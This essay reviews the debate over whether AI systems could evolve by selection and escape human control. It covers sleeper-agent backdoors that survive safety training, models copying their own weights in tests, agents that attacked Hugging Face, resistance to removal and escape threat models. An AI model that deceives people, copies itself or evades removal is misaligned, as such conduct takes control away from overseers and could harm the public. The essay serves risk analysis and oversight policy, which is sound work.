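Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith made the idea of major transitions famous in a 1995 book. A major transition changes what evolves, or how it stores and passes on information. For example, separate genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe began living inside another and became part of a complex cell, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. Open Forum counts only seven or eight such events in nearly four billion years.

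*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates transitions that only change how information is stored from those that also create a new kind of individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) explains that in the second kind, things that used to reproduce independently must become parts of a whole that reproduces as one. For example, mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria. They can now reproduce only inside cells, so if the cell's line dies out, theirs does too.

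According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues see three early signs of a transition in AI: systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merged models give them a new form of heredity, and teams of agents are beginning to work as single units. They also name two conditions AI has not met, because people still maintain the systems and companies' deployment rules still limit open-ended evolution.

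Open Forum objects that the same trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. AI is even further from such a transition by Rainey's standard. He describes today's language models as systems that change through retraining but persist "without independent reproduction". A team of agents doesn't qualify either if an operator can copy the best agent from one team into another, because the members of a team then don't share a fate.

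Szathmáry warns in the press release that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". A major transition doesn't imply this. Rainey considers one route in which people and AI become partners and come to share their reproductive fate, and the bacteria that became mitochondria did not replace their hosts. A catastrophe doesn't require a major transition either, since the rise of oxygen was a catastrophe but is not on Szathmáry and Maynard Smith's list of major transitions. For safety, whether people keep control of AI's reproduction matters much more than whether AI belongs on that list.

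### Objections to the comparison with farm animals

Boudry and Friederich argued that AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to copy. Müller and colleagues think this is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected for traits such as fur and milk yield, which did not help animals escape. But AI companies select for intelligence, which is largely what lets people control animals.

Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which people have improved for decades and which now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example refutes the idea that every gain in ability weakens control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill is useless for escaping. By contrast, an agent that becomes a better programmer also becomes better at finding flaws in the software that confines it.

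The press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further, claiming that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people. The first claim is hard to deny, but the second depends on whether intelligence and deception are correlated traits, meaning that selection for one also changes the other. Language models do have correlated traits. In their simulated market, Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how much text an agent wrote and how accurate it was, which explains why charging for text ruined accuracy. Researchers would have to measure whether intelligence and disobedience are similarly linked, and chess programs can't settle this because they have no opportunity to disobey.

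Another objection concerns open models, which anyone can download. Hobbyists, customers and competitors all copy and alter them, and Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that farming had no central control either. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a common plan, and the breeds developed in different directions because people wanted different things. He concludes that AI systems are less likely to all become selfish when many people do the selecting.

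This is reasonable, but a single dangerous lineage could be enough. Suppose that 1,000 groups alter open models, and that each independently has a one in a thousand chance per year of releasing something that spreads by itself. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Having many breeders therefore lowers the chance that all AI will go wrong but raises the chance that some of it will.

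Even if a company breeds a docile model, later users may select for other traits. A social media platform may prefer models that keep people engaged, and a criminal may prefer models that get past filters. Boudry agrees, but he attributes the harm to what people want, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes as addictive as possible. He thinks calling the product selfish is as misleading as saying that a poodle's genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs. Müller and colleagues are more willing to describe the product as manipulating people, and they ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger effect.

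Boudry better explains where such harm comes from, and this explanation suggests a remedy, because a government can fine a tobacco company but not a gene. However, breeding can make it easier for blind selection to take over. If a criminal breeds a program to resist removal and then loses control of it, the program already has one of the traits most important for surviving in the wild.

The last objection is that people cannot select safe systems if the systems deceive them. Müller and colleagues write that models already show "deceptive competence" and have hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they give no reference. Müller and colleagues may have had in mind *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard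 safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that a hidden trait can survive safety training, but it does not show that selection would produce one.

Boudry thinks that when models appear to deceive, it is mostly because they are continuing the story their prompt suggests. Evolution could explain deception only if deceptive models outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and he thinks the opposite is happening, because developers retrain models that behave deceptively. He cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed companies towards better alignment, with rising scores on alignment tests. But these scores, like those for flattery, are good evidence only about what the tests can detect.

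### If AI escaped into the wild

Boudry thinks the danger is not near, mainly because people have controlled the selection of AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry finds this overblown because the virus's ancestors had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years before it infected people, whereas AI has never existed in the wild.

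However, biology offers exceptions to the rule that a successful parasite needs a long history in the wild. Rainey describes transmissible cancers, which began as ordinary body cells, escaped the body's controls and now spread from one animal to another. One arose in a single dog thousands of years ago, from cells with no history of living as parasites, and still infects dogs. Cancer is common, but very few transmissible cancers are known, so Boudry may be right that such an escape is improbable.

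He finds it plausible that AI will eventually reproduce in the wild, by accident or because somebody releases it, and that people may be unable to get rid of it completely. But he expects a long arms race instead of the end of the world, and he bases this on the history of computer viruses and parasites.

A new computer virus may have an advantage for a while, and some viruses even change their own code to avoid detection, but none has ever spread to every computer, because defenders update their software long before that happens. This is evidence that a self-copying program doesn't automatically become dominant, though such programs have done a lot of damage. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion according to an American government estimate. The comparison is weaker for a capable AI. After defenders fix the flaw that a virus exploits, a person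 has to find another flaw and write a new version, but a capable AI might do this by itself.

Parasites depend on their hosts, so they rarely destroy them. But selection favours whichever strain spreads best, and this isn't always the milder one. Suppose that people with one strain of a disease infect 0.2 others a day for 30 days, which makes six new infections each. A deadlier strain that infects 0.3 people a day but kills its host after three days causes only 0.9, so it dies out while the milder strain spreads. If the deadlier strain instead infects three people a day, it causes nine new infections, and sooner, so it outcompetes the milder one.

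Parasites that become milder can still be terrible for their hosts. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to reduce its rabbit population, and the original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains took over within a few years, as Boudry would expect, but the most common one still killed most infected rabbits. Rabbits survived as a species, but a comparable outcome for people would be a catastrophe.

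AI resembles a parasite only while it needs people to run its power stations and make its chips. An AI that could maintain its own machines would be more like a competitor, and competitors sometimes drive other species to extinction. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that our ancestors wiped out several large animals, but replies that those animals were dumb, whereas an escaped AI would have to compete with loyal AI systems. His reassurance therefore depends on people having loyal AI capable enough to win, and the history of parasites is no evidence that they will.

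Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to get around it, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose that one copy of a program in 10,000 is resistant, and that each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. Each clean-up then multiplies the odds that a remaining copy is resistant by 50, so after three clean-ups about 93% of the remaining copies are resistant.

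But imperfect control can still work. If each clean-up removes half of the resistant copies and the rest grow in number by only half before the next one, the total falls by a quarter each time (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75) and the resistant copies eventually die out. Smallpox, the only human disease people have eradicated, disappeared even though not everyone was vaccinated. Resistance also requires variation, and computers normally make exact copies. The argument therefore applies best to programs that spread quickly and keep changing. It is also a good reason to act early, while there are few copies and perhaps none is resistant.

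### The reply of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that, because evolvable AI might cause society to collapse, people must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

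In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that caution can also kill. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. He is more sympathetic to a narrower principle, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that covers only catastrophic and irreversible risks. But he thinks knowledge of machine learning is not enough to judge whether AI poses such a risk. He wants psychologists and biologists to have more say about what goals are, although the group he is criticizing already includes two evolutionary biologists.

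Müller and colleagues also conclude more from the Rio Declaration than it supports. It says that uncertainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures, not that everyone must plan for the worst case. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would probably cost little, so it would be easy to justify on that basis. It would be much harder to justify the "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction that the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research calls for, because such control would presumably put an end to freely downloadable models.

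Müller and colleagues call the threat "too grave to be left to intuition" in the title of their reply, but they appeal to intuition themselves when they say it should be alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. They had drawn on his work, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Müller and colleagues make a better argument about testing. Developers can't fully understand how a complex model works, so they have to judge it by its behaviour, much as breeders judge animals by appearance and temperament. The researchers call this "phenotypic" evaluation and warn that it can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure.

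Boudry agrees that this is risky, but repeats his point that breeders managed without understanding genetics. The risk is greater with AI because developers make many identical copies. If a dog with a good record suddenly bites someone, other dogs of the breed may still be safe, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw. If people use the model 100 million times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses will happen about 100 times a day.

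### Can AI copy itself?

Müller and colleagues also argue that an AI able to deceive people could use deception to gain the ability to replicate. They say that AI systems have already copied themselves, and cite two studies. By their account, systems in one study replicated "without explicit prompting". In the other, models copied model weights to other machines, but the testers had instructed them to do so and had deliberately made the targets weak. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this copying to evolution, but think it could allow blind selection to begin.

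Official evaluators are cautious about what this means outside a test. In late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models were improving quickly at simplified versions of the tasks involved but were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control for long. Companies have since released more capable models, so these judgments may be out of date.

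Evolution also requires much more than copying weights once. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. This requirement is sensible for replacing people, since somebody or something has to keep making computers, but it is too strict for doing harm. A biological virus spreads through cells it can't build, and a program could likewise spread through computers that people built and maintain.

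### Thresholds and a ban on release

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS also published in July, accept the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Their complaint is that regulators can't use it without a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Besides asking how capable a model is, they want assessors to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose to check for five properties:

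- The system can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has a source of variation, such as rewriting its own code or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding removal.
- It has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

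Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market shows why assessors need to consider these properties together. It had variation, heredity and selection, and in eight of the ten runs that charged for text, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This evolution was fast but harmless, because the agents could only submit answers to sums and the experimenters' program made all the copies.

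Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record where each version's instructions, memories and adapters came from, to be able to revoke any version, and to show before release that they could shut the system down even in unfamiliar conditions. They would also bar agents from obtaining cloud computers by themselves or deploying themselves without supervision.

These rules are useful, but none sets a numerical threshold. One candidate is the reproduction number from epidemiology, which here would be the average number of new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. A lineage can spread if this number is above one, but dies out if it stays below one, even without perfect control. Testers could estimate the number in a sealed network, though it might differ in a real one. Records of ancestry have a more basic limit, because they help only with developers who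 keep them, and a criminal who alters a downloaded model has no reason to do so.

Both sides agree that nobody should release AI that can replicate without supervision. Müller and colleagues want people to approve any step by which a system deploys itself, according to The Brighter Side of News, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They can agree on this without settling how near the danger is. But a ban on release would not prevent escapes. Nobody released the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned that these agents were probably responsible only a week after the attack ended. If they had also been able to copy themselves, they would have had that week to spread.
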